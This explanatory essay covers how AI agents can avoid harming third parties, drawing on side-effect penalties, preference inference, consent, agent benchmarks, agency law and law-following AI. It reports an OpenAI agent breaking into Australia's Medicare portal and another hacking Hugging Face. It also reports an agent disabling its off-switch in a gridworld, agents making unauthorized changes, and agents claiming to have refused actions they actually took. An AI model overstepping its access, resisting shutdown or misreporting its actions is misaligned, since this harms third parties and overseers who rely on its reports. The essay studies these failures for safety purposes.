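The idea was tested in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares, where two agents each have to make a box. Both need the only key to the factory, and the second agent follows a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent (α<sub>2</sub>) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
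| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives almost no weight to the second, it leaves with the key. Returning the key makes the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so the first agent returns it if it gives the second a weight of just over 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which no longer improves the total. Many side effects are probably like the key, in that avoiding them takes little effort and helps others much more. For example, the booking agent can release three unwanted slots with one message.

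An agent might also avoid the penalty forever by renewing its holds, because the formula counts other people only when the task ends. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes the task if every step has a negative reward, rewards aren't discounted and finishing is possible. They also give a version of the formula that counts other people's rewards at every step.

The larger difficulty is finding *V*. The experiments supplied it, but a booking agent would have to guess how much a week's delay matters to a stranger. Even if its guesses were good, there is no common scale for comparing one patient's pain with another's lost wages.

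### Penalties for lost options

Other methods avoid guessing what people want and penalize the agent for closing off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a multiple of this penalty from the agent's reward:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

*R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states *S* when the agent starts from the current state *s<sub>t</sub>* instead of a baseline *s'<sub>t</sub>*.

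The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, an agent took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. A booking agent might try to stop other patients from booking. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent that earns its reward when the clinic confirms a booking could then cancel the booking to remove the difference from the baseline.

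Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing can be harmful. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it over the seats.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses

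$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the reward for the task, and *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If holding four slots changes the agent's scores on three auxiliary goals from 10 each to 12, 11 and 10, the fraction is 3/30. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.067. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that gains power may become harder to correct.

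The auxiliary goals can be random. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because breaking something interferes with many goals at once. The full method passed all five of their tests, while relative reachability passed three. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random goal could work in larger simulations.

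A simpler version that compared outcomes only one step ahead failed when the harm came later. An agent that disabled its off-switch received a penalty of about 1, although the shutdown it avoided would have changed its score by 250. Holding a slot may likewise look harmless until a patient calls two days later. The full method compares outcomes several steps ahead, which requires a model of the clinic. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that the original method has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee on how often violations occur.

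A more basic problem is that both penalties measure the agent's own options. If the agent can release its holds at any time, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability may not penalize the holds, even though a patient who calls in the meantime can't get an appointment.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure the bystander's options directly. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the information that a person's actions carry about what happens next:

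$$E_B = I(\text{bystander's actions};\ \text{future state})$$

A patient who is equally likely to choose any of four appointment dates has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence over the date. If the agent holds three of them, only one is left and her influence falls to zero.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in randomly generated gridworlds that also contained a bystander. In 27–96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant that didn't favor the user. Any loss counts, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much they lost. The measure also gives a healthy patient's lost choice the same weight as a sick patient's. A booking agent could still use it to detect that its holds affect someone, even if the agent can't estimate how much that person minds.

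### Wishes inferred from the state of the world

The places people use contain evidence of what those people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this evidence to fill in what an instruction leaves out.

Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in the middle of a room that Alice has crossed 20 times. If she were careless, she might have a 10% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing, so it would survive all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If she takes care to avoid it, it certainly survives. If the robot initially considered the two equally likely, it should now assign an 89% probability to Alice taking care.

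Shah and colleagues' program applies the same reasoning to every history that could have produced the present state *s*<sub>0</sub>:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in }s_0}p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

It assumes that Alice is noisily rational, as in the pedestrian forecasts described earlier, and finds the preferences θ that make the present state most likely. The robot then balances these preferences against its instructions.

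Unlike a general penalty on change, this method can distinguish wanted side effects from unwanted ones. In one gridworld, Alice had used a battery to keep a toy train running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and used the remaining battery for it. The penalties discouraged touching that battery. In another gridworld, a robot with a penalty for any change broke a moving train to keep it in the same place.

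The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase is then equally likely whether or not she cares, so the robot learned nothing and broke it. The robot avoided the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then went past the vase.

A booking agent could use similar evidence. If the clinic leaves two slots empty every morning, it may be keeping them for emergencies, and the agent should not book them. But they may also be empty because nobody has updated the calendar. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), which extends the method to more complex simulations, gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, and a robot that will preserve the mess if it assumes he likes it.

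The agent can make a worse error when the arrangement it observes is unjust. Suppose patients without internet access always get the latest appointments because everyone else books online at midnight. The waiting list reflects who had power over it, but the agent may conclude that these patients don't mind waiting. More observations of the same list would only make it more confident. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both how rational people are and what they prefer. Someone has to add an assumption about which arrangements reflect real wishes. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead tell Alice about a conflict and ask her, but the booking agent isn't in contact with the other patients.

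### Consent as a condition

The methods so far weigh a person's interests without giving her a say. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that ideally anyone an action might harm should consent to it. For example, an agent that posts a group photo for Alice would need her friends' consent as well as hers.

Singh sets demanding criteria for valid consent. The person must communicate her consent, and nobody may coerce her. She must be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to agree and have true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to. She must also meet legal conditions such as a minimum age, and the party seeking consent must not mislead her or have power over her.

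Taken literally, this would stop the agent from booking even the free slot on Friday, since someone else might want it. Booking that slot is justified because first come, first served is a reasonably fair rule, but the rule doesn't justify holding four slots or exaggerating the knee problem. A weaker justification is that patients accept the clinic's booking rules by using the clinic. This relies on tacit consent, and Singh cites the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism of that idea. If living in a country counts as consent to its laws, people who object are bound just like everyone else. A patient with only one clinic nearby is in much the same position.

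An agent should not presume someone's consent when it can wait for her answer. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space finds old videos in the folder of a colleague who is on leave until Monday. She may well not want them, but she hasn't said so. Since she can answer on Monday, presuming her consent to their deletion would save only a few days. The agent should wait or, if the disk is nearly full, move the videos to an archive and tell her where they are.

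An unconscious patient can't answer on Monday, and perhaps never will. If a hospital's agent requests her allergy record from the clinic, it is reasonable to presume her consent because the request serves her and delay could kill her. Presuming consent is less reasonable if the man's agent learns that she is in hospital and asks for her appointment. She can't use it and might agree to give it up, but she could also lose her place in the queue, and the agent presuming her consent works for the man who would benefit. The clinic is better placed to release the slot and keep a later one for her.

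In both cases, presumed consent is a prediction of what she would say. It may excuse an agent that acts in good faith, but if the prediction is wrong, the agent has still acted without her consent.

### When to ask, wait or act

An agent can decide whether to ask by comparing the expected harm of each option. Suppose it has booked Friday and is about to cancel the man's old appointment. It finds one under his name, but there is a 10% chance that it belongs to another patient with the same name. Cancelling her appointment would do her 100 units of harm. Asking the man counts as 2 units, and waiting a day for the clinic to check counts as 5. If the clinic can restore a cancelled appointment, a mistake that the patient notices in time counts as only 10.

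| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cancel now | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Ask the man, who knows the date of his appointment | 2 |
| Ask the man, who doesn't remember it, then cancel | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Wait for the clinic to check | 5 |
| Cancel reversibly; she has a 90% chance of noticing in time | 0.1 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) = 1.9 |
| Cancel reversibly; she has a 10% chance of noticing in time | 0.1 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100) = 9.1 |

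If the man knows the date, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. If he doesn't, asking only adds delay. A reversible action does the least harm when the other patient is likely to notice it, but she won't normally check for a cancellation nobody told her about, so the agent would have to make sure the clinic notifies her.

If the agent asks the man, he can identify his own appointment, but he can't agree to give up the other patient's for her. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever sets its objective, while the law of agency also protects third parties. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but those people rarely received notice or a way to challenge the action.

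*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows an agent to act only if it has dealt with every assumption behind the action, either by checking it, getting an answer from the user, or telling the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The paper rejects weighing the burden of asking a question against the chance of a mistake.

The main argument for this stricter rule is that agents often have no basis for a figure like 10%. If a search returns only the first match, the result can look the same whether one patient matches or two. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act equally often in both cases before it asks a question if nothing it can look up distinguishes them. The drawback of the stricter rule is constant interruption. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that language models already tend to intervene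 when they have a justified action available. The strict rule seems right for irreversible changes to other people's records, where checking usually takes little effort. Even then, telling the user about a doubt doesn't give the other patient a chance to object.

### Tests of language-model agents

Completing a task can hide the harm an agent caused along the way, which *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls "harmful success". *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures a related problem, changes that the user didn't authorize. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. For each task, a program compared every change the agent made with a list of permitted changes.

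The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most tasks. On ambiguous requests, the overall rate was 38.8%, even though the agents' instructions were to ask instead of guessing. About half of the runs with violations affected someone outside the workspace.

The paper also reports unauthorized changes in 12.8% of successful runs. This overstates the problem, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as successful. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The test measures breaches of permission rather than harm, so an unnecessary internal comment and an email to the wrong customer both count as violations. Telling agents to confirm their actions first cut violations by 52–71% in three models, but lowered their task completion rates by 13–17 percentage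 points.

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 older models and three newer ones on requests such as cancelling a flight for a named passenger. When the search showed one reservation but reported a total of two, 23 of the older models acted on the visible one in more than half of their runs, compared with six when the search listed both. The newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always opened the second reservation and then never acted. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in at least 93% of runs. Better models therefore can't fully make up for a search tool that leaves out other matching people.

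The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. Thirteen older models handled 87 tasks for a user who knew their own street address. The first-match row shows what happened when the search returned the other customer.

| What the search returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
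| First match only | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street addresses partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| An account only after the user gave the right street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer matched, the models completed 66.0% of tasks, so the street check did not reduce task completion. The check's zero counts follow from its design if the user is truthful. A real shop would also need to verify identity, since a neighbor could know the street. Partly hiding the addresses created a different leak, because agents often read out both street names to ask which was right.

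When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older models a way to undo their changes, models that had previously held back acted more often, but the models did not become more open with users. Of the 12 that acted despite the count of a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a worse pattern, in which agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

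Asking also helped only when the answer could resolve the agent's doubt. In the simulated shop, two of the newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not identify the right customer, and none followed an answer that did.

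## Software agents inside human institutions

The safeguard that worked best in the simulated shop was the shop's own rule that no account opened until the user gave the right street. Because of this rule, even a careless model couldn't change a stranger's records. Banks, courts and public offices have many rules of this kind, which let strangers deal with each other without negotiating. Software agents now work inside these institutions at speeds the people who wrote the rules never had to consider.

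### How institutions replace negotiation

When a buyer and a seller are in different countries, the buyer would rather receive the goods before paying, and the seller would rather be paid before shipping them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that banks and shipping companies solve this problem with a standard procedure of at least nine steps, from the contract to the final payment. Online shops need less paperwork. Desai and Riedl describe how one of them ordered DVDs from an independent seller on Amazon in 2009 and never received them. He worried that the seller had his credit card number, but Amazon told him that it never passes card numbers to sellers, a rule that protected him even though he had never asked for it.

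Public offices work in a similar way. Suppose a woman wants to extend her house. The city posts a notice and gives her neighbors 21 days to object, so she doesn't have to bargain with each of them. An official then decides, and anyone who disagrees can appeal.

Many of these safeguards depend on people working slowly.

| Safeguard | What it settles between strangers | How a fast agent can defeat it |
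|---|---|---|
| Queue | Who goes first | It takes every free place before a person has loaded the page |
| Notice period | Whether anyone objects | It files more proposals than people can read in time |
| Access permission | Who may see or change what | It tries one route after another until one opens |
| Approval by an official | Whether a request is proper | It sends more requests than she can check |
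| Appeal | How to correct a mistake | It repeats the mistake hundreds of times before anyone hears the first appeal |

An official who approves 20 requests in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If an agent sends her 400, she has 72 seconds for each. She still signs every request, but her signature no longer means that she has read the request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that constant approval leads to fatigue and superficial consent. It recommends saving human attention for steps that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user.

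Sometimes the effort of writing requests is the only limit on how many a person can send. An office may never have set a cap because each request took an hour to write. Once software writes them, that limit disappears without anyone changing a rule.

Speed also multiplies mistakes. If an agent makes *r* changes an hour, and the people affected need *T* hours to notice and stop it, the number of changes it makes first is

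$$n = rT$$

A clerk who updates 12 records an hour gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, while an agent that updates one a second gets through 86,400 in 24 hours. If someone checks for errors once a day, the agent can repeat a mistake on 900 times as many records as the clerk before anyone notices.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the government agency Services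 Australia's portal.

In a later email to Services Australia, OpenAI said that the agent had used the portal's public interface to run its own commands on the server, without needing to log in. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
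|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

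OpenAI caused most of the delay because it found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. But Services Australia's procedures were also designed for a human pace. Its security center operates around the clock, yet the warning went to an inbox for tips from the public that staff checked once a day, and they found it after 35.5 hours. An agent that makes one change a second could make about 128,000 changes in that time.

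OpenAI could have prevented the breach by letting the agent reach only approved websites. A rule to stop when a site refuses access might also have been enough, since the agent had already failed to get into the health institute's data. Services Australia could have prevented the breach by fixing the flaw in its portal. Faster monitoring would have shortened the delay but probably not stopped the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes and acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorized ways.

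Another OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the attack had ended and the FBI had learned of it. An institution therefore can't count on an agent's developer to warn it in time.

After OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government is planning a regulator that could penalize AI companies that don't report such incidents quickly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A government review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Prime Minister Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. He did not directly answer whether OpenAI had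 escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Many offences depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish when a program selected the action.

### Loyalty, third parties and disclosure

The law of agency has long dealt with people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders stock for a shop. Desai and Riedl use this law as a list of problems that developers need to solve, but they don't want courts to apply it directly to software. Their earlier paper pointed out that computer scientists neglect third parties.

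A human agent owes her principal loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of her own. She must also stay within her authority, part of which is implied. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., and then gets on the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over others that cost $100 and $75. The choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because the delivery was urgent and a reasonable person might have done the same.

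The boss can authorize the extra expense because he pays for it, but he can't authorize the assistant to take another customer's place in the courier's queue, because that place isn't his to give. An agent's loyalty to its principal therefore needs a limit, especially if the agent is very good at serving that principal.

Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. It generally binds principals to contracts that their agents had actual or apparent authority to make. Otherwise, a principal could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest. If the shop's buyer doesn't reveal whom she works for, she becomes a party to the contract herself and may have to pay, so she has a good reason to disclose it.

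Software has no money and doesn't fear debt, so financial liability gives it no reason to name its principal. But developers can program an agent to name its principal every time, whereas a human agent can choose to stay silent. The disclosure rules that Desai and Riedl describe cover who the principal is, but don't require an agent to reveal that it is software. A person who receives a message may need to know both.

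Companies remain responsible for what their software tells people. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honor it. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the defense. Limiting the chatbot to discounts on the airline's current price list would have prevented the dispute.

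Desai and Riedl are less worried than many legal scholars about agents getting out of control in online commerce. An agent can't buy two pints of blueberries unless the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop can use its programming interface to control what agents do. This argument is good for large retailers but weaker for a small office that takes requests by email. Interfaces can also fail to stop an agent, as when the Medicare agent broke in through one.

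A business that offers no interface can also be drawn into a transaction. Desai and Riedl cite allegations that Grubhub, a food delivery platform, added restaurants without their permission, which led to delayed orders and customer complaints. Those allegations concern a company's decision, but an AI agent that orders by phone or through a web form could put a restaurant in the same position. In both cases, the remedy would be to ask the restaurant first.

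### Agents that refuse to break the law

Human agents have no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and being ordered to break the law doesn't excuse them from liability. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build the same limit into software agents. An agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to take illegal actions, no matter who requested them.

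They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. A henchman avoids offences that are easy to detect and trace. It is therefore most dangerous to people who are unlikely to notice what it has done, like the customer who learned three weeks later that a billing agent had merged her account.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents follow the law by reading and reasoning about it directly, without anyone translating statutes into code. Language models can already do this with some reliability, and leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. The proposal gives priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and leaves open whether agents should sometimes take an action that might be illegal. The case for law-following agents is strongest in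 government work, where the threat of liability is a weak safeguard because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits.

One objection to giving software legal duties is that a program can't intend anything, so it can't commit an offence that requires intent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers can often ignore the mental element. For example, an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with a law against doing so knowingly or recklessly, whether or not it can know anything.

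Desai and Riedl warn that treating software like a person could lead to legal personhood, which companies could use to avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do. O'Keefe and colleagues want to give agents duties without rights or personhood, and they see these duties as a supplement to companies' liability. That answers the objection in principle, but a company might still argue in court that it had done enough by buying an agent that passed a test for following the law.

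A more basic question is why agents should follow the law when developers could encode what people want instead. One argument in the discussion of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early version of the proposal, is that an agent following human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The reply there is that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that democratic legislatures give laws a legitimacy that a developer's choice of values lacks. The case for following the law is particularly strong when third parties are affected, because an agent that follows preferences will usually follow those of its principal, while the law also protects people who aren't there to state theirs.

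The hardest objection to answer is that existing laws were written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI, and suggests that legislators may have to change the law. Until they do, an agent can overwhelm an office with requests without breaking any law.

The proposal also focuses on deployment, and would require anyone who wants to use an agent in a high-stakes setting to show first that it follows the law. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was still inside OpenAI, so a check before deployment would have come too late.

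### What public documents reveal about third parties

*When Agents Act Unwatched* examines how much the public can find out about the controls on software agents. It covers 63 documents from 2020 onward: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One main coder graded how clearly each document described various functions. The table shows how many of the 63 documents described each function clearly or partly.

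| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| A check before a consequential step | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

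The only document with a clear way to challenge an action was about designing AI systems in general, not about a particular agent.

These figures don't show how often people can challenge an agent's actions in practice. A paper that tests whether agents can book flights is unlikely to describe an appeals process, and companies may have unpublished controls. The coder chose documents for their detail, and the study reports no check by a second coder. The study also had no separate category for notifying third parties, so its conclusion that they are rarely notified is an interpretation rather than a count.

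Still, the study identifies a real problem with relying on records. A developer may be able to reconstruct every step an agent took, while a coworker whose file it moved doesn't know that an agent was involved. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, she may need to know only what the agent did to her file, on what authority, which organization is responsible and how to get it corrected. She doesn't need the full log, which could expose other people's data.

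### Driving rules that carry over

The stopping formula for cars includes *vρ*, the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. The counterpart for an agent is *rT*, the number of changes it makes before anyone stops it. Unlike *ρ*, which is the car's own delay, *T* is mostly other people's delay, so making the agent react faster won't help an office that checks its inbox once a day. An agent should choose its rate based on how quickly others can object, just as a careful driver chooses a speed based on how far she can see.

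Software agents can keep safety margins too. They can leave some appointments free or use only part of an office's spare capacity, so that an unexpected rush doesn't make other people wait.

Some duties also hold when someone else has made a mistake. Under RSS, for example, a car must brake if it can when another driver runs a red light. Services Australia was responsible for fixing the flaw in the Medicare portal, but that didn't entitle the agent to use it. Similarly, if a clerk sends an agent the wrong person's file, the agent should report the mistake and leave the file unread.

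"Right of way is given, not taken" may be the most useful of the RSS rules here. Even if an agent has the password to a system and the system accepts its booking, the agent may not have been entitled to make it. For example, an agent that reaches a booking page first still shouldn't take all the appointments.

### Where the analogy with driving fails

Engineers may disagree about whether 20 metres is a safe gap between a car and a pedestrian, but they can all measure it. Nobody has a similar unit for how close an agent has come to harming someone's interests. A five-day delay in sending a housing record may make no difference to one tenant, while another may lose her home because she needed the record for an eviction hearing.

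Physics limits how far a pedestrian can get in a second, so engineers can compute her reachable set. An email's spread has no such limit, since its recipient can forward it to one person or to a million. But institutions can create their own limits. If an agent has read-only access to one folder and a payment card capped at $200, its designer can list much of what it could do directly. That list serves as a reachable set, although it covers the agent's own actions and leaves out how other people might respond.

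Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets a car check its distance to each road user separately, because the responses it must make to them never conflict. In an office, the effects of different agents' requests add up. Ten agents may each pass their own check, because the office could easily handle the requests from any one of them, yet together bring it to a standstill.

The largest difference is that stopping is a less reliable safeguard for an agent than for a car. A car that has stopped in a suitable place won't run into anyone. An agent can stop working at any time, but stopping doesn't recall a sent email or refund a ticket. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that restoring a file doesn't undo a notification that has already gone out. Stopping halfway can even make things worse. If an agent moving a family to a different flight stops after cancelling the old tickets, the family has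 no flight.

The agent needs a fail-safe plan suited to the task, like the robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed. It could reserve the new seats before cancelling the old ones, so that the family has a flight no matter when the agent stops. If no order of steps is safe, the agent should ask before it begins.

### An example: 600 requests to a small office

Suppose a landlord's agent wants 600 building files from a county records office. The office has two clerks, who can each answer ten requests a day. The public normally sends 16 requests a day, so the clerks can answer only four more a day.

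The agent sends all 600 requests in ten minutes one evening. The clerks answer in order of arrival, so they need 30 working days to get through them. A man who asks for a file the next morning waits six weeks, although he would normally have had it the same day. Because the clerks gain on the backlog by only four requests a day, it lasts for

$$\frac{600}{20-16} = 150 \text{ working days}$$

During that time, 2,400 members of the public send requests and wait an average of 15 working days. All of the agent's requests may be legal, and none of the people waiting ever dealt with the agent.

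If the clerks instead answered the public first and spent only their remaining time on the agent's 600 requests, the batch would take 150 working days and nobody else would have to wait. The landlord would get the last file 120 working days later than before, which is a small harm compared with the delay everyone else would otherwise face. But the clerks can do this only if they can tell which requests belong to the batch.

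The limits below are an illustration and don't come from any law or standard.

| | Illustrative limit | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | All bulk requests together use at most half of the office's spare capacity | The agent sends two requests a day |
| Reversibility | The agent waits for answers before sending more, and withdraws requests if the office asks | If it asked for the wrong kind of file, it has wasted a tenth of a day's work instead of 30 days' |
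| Notice | Each request names the landlord, states that software sent it, and gives a batch number and a person to contact | The clerks can put the batch behind other requests and reach someone who can stop it |

At two requests a day, the agent would need 300 working days to get all 600 files, which the landlord could reasonably find too slow. So its first message should ask whether the office can export them all at once. This might take a clerk an afternoon and would be better for everyone.

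The agent can't enforce the rate limit by itself, because it doesn't know the office's spare capacity or what other agents are sending. If ten agents each sent two requests a day, they would bring the office's daily total to 36, and its backlog would grow by 16 a day. So the office has to publish a total allowance and divide it up. It should count requests by principal, or the landlord could get ten shares by using ten agents.

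An office that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set the allowance close to zero, which would obstruct a journalist with a good reason to ask for hundreds of files. She would need a way to appeal, and the office would need a deadline for answering her.

Putting every request from software at the back of the queue would also be unfair. A blind tenant might use an agent because she can't fill in the office's form, and her single request burdens the office no more than anyone else's. Limiting the number of requests per principal would slow down the landlord without affecting her.
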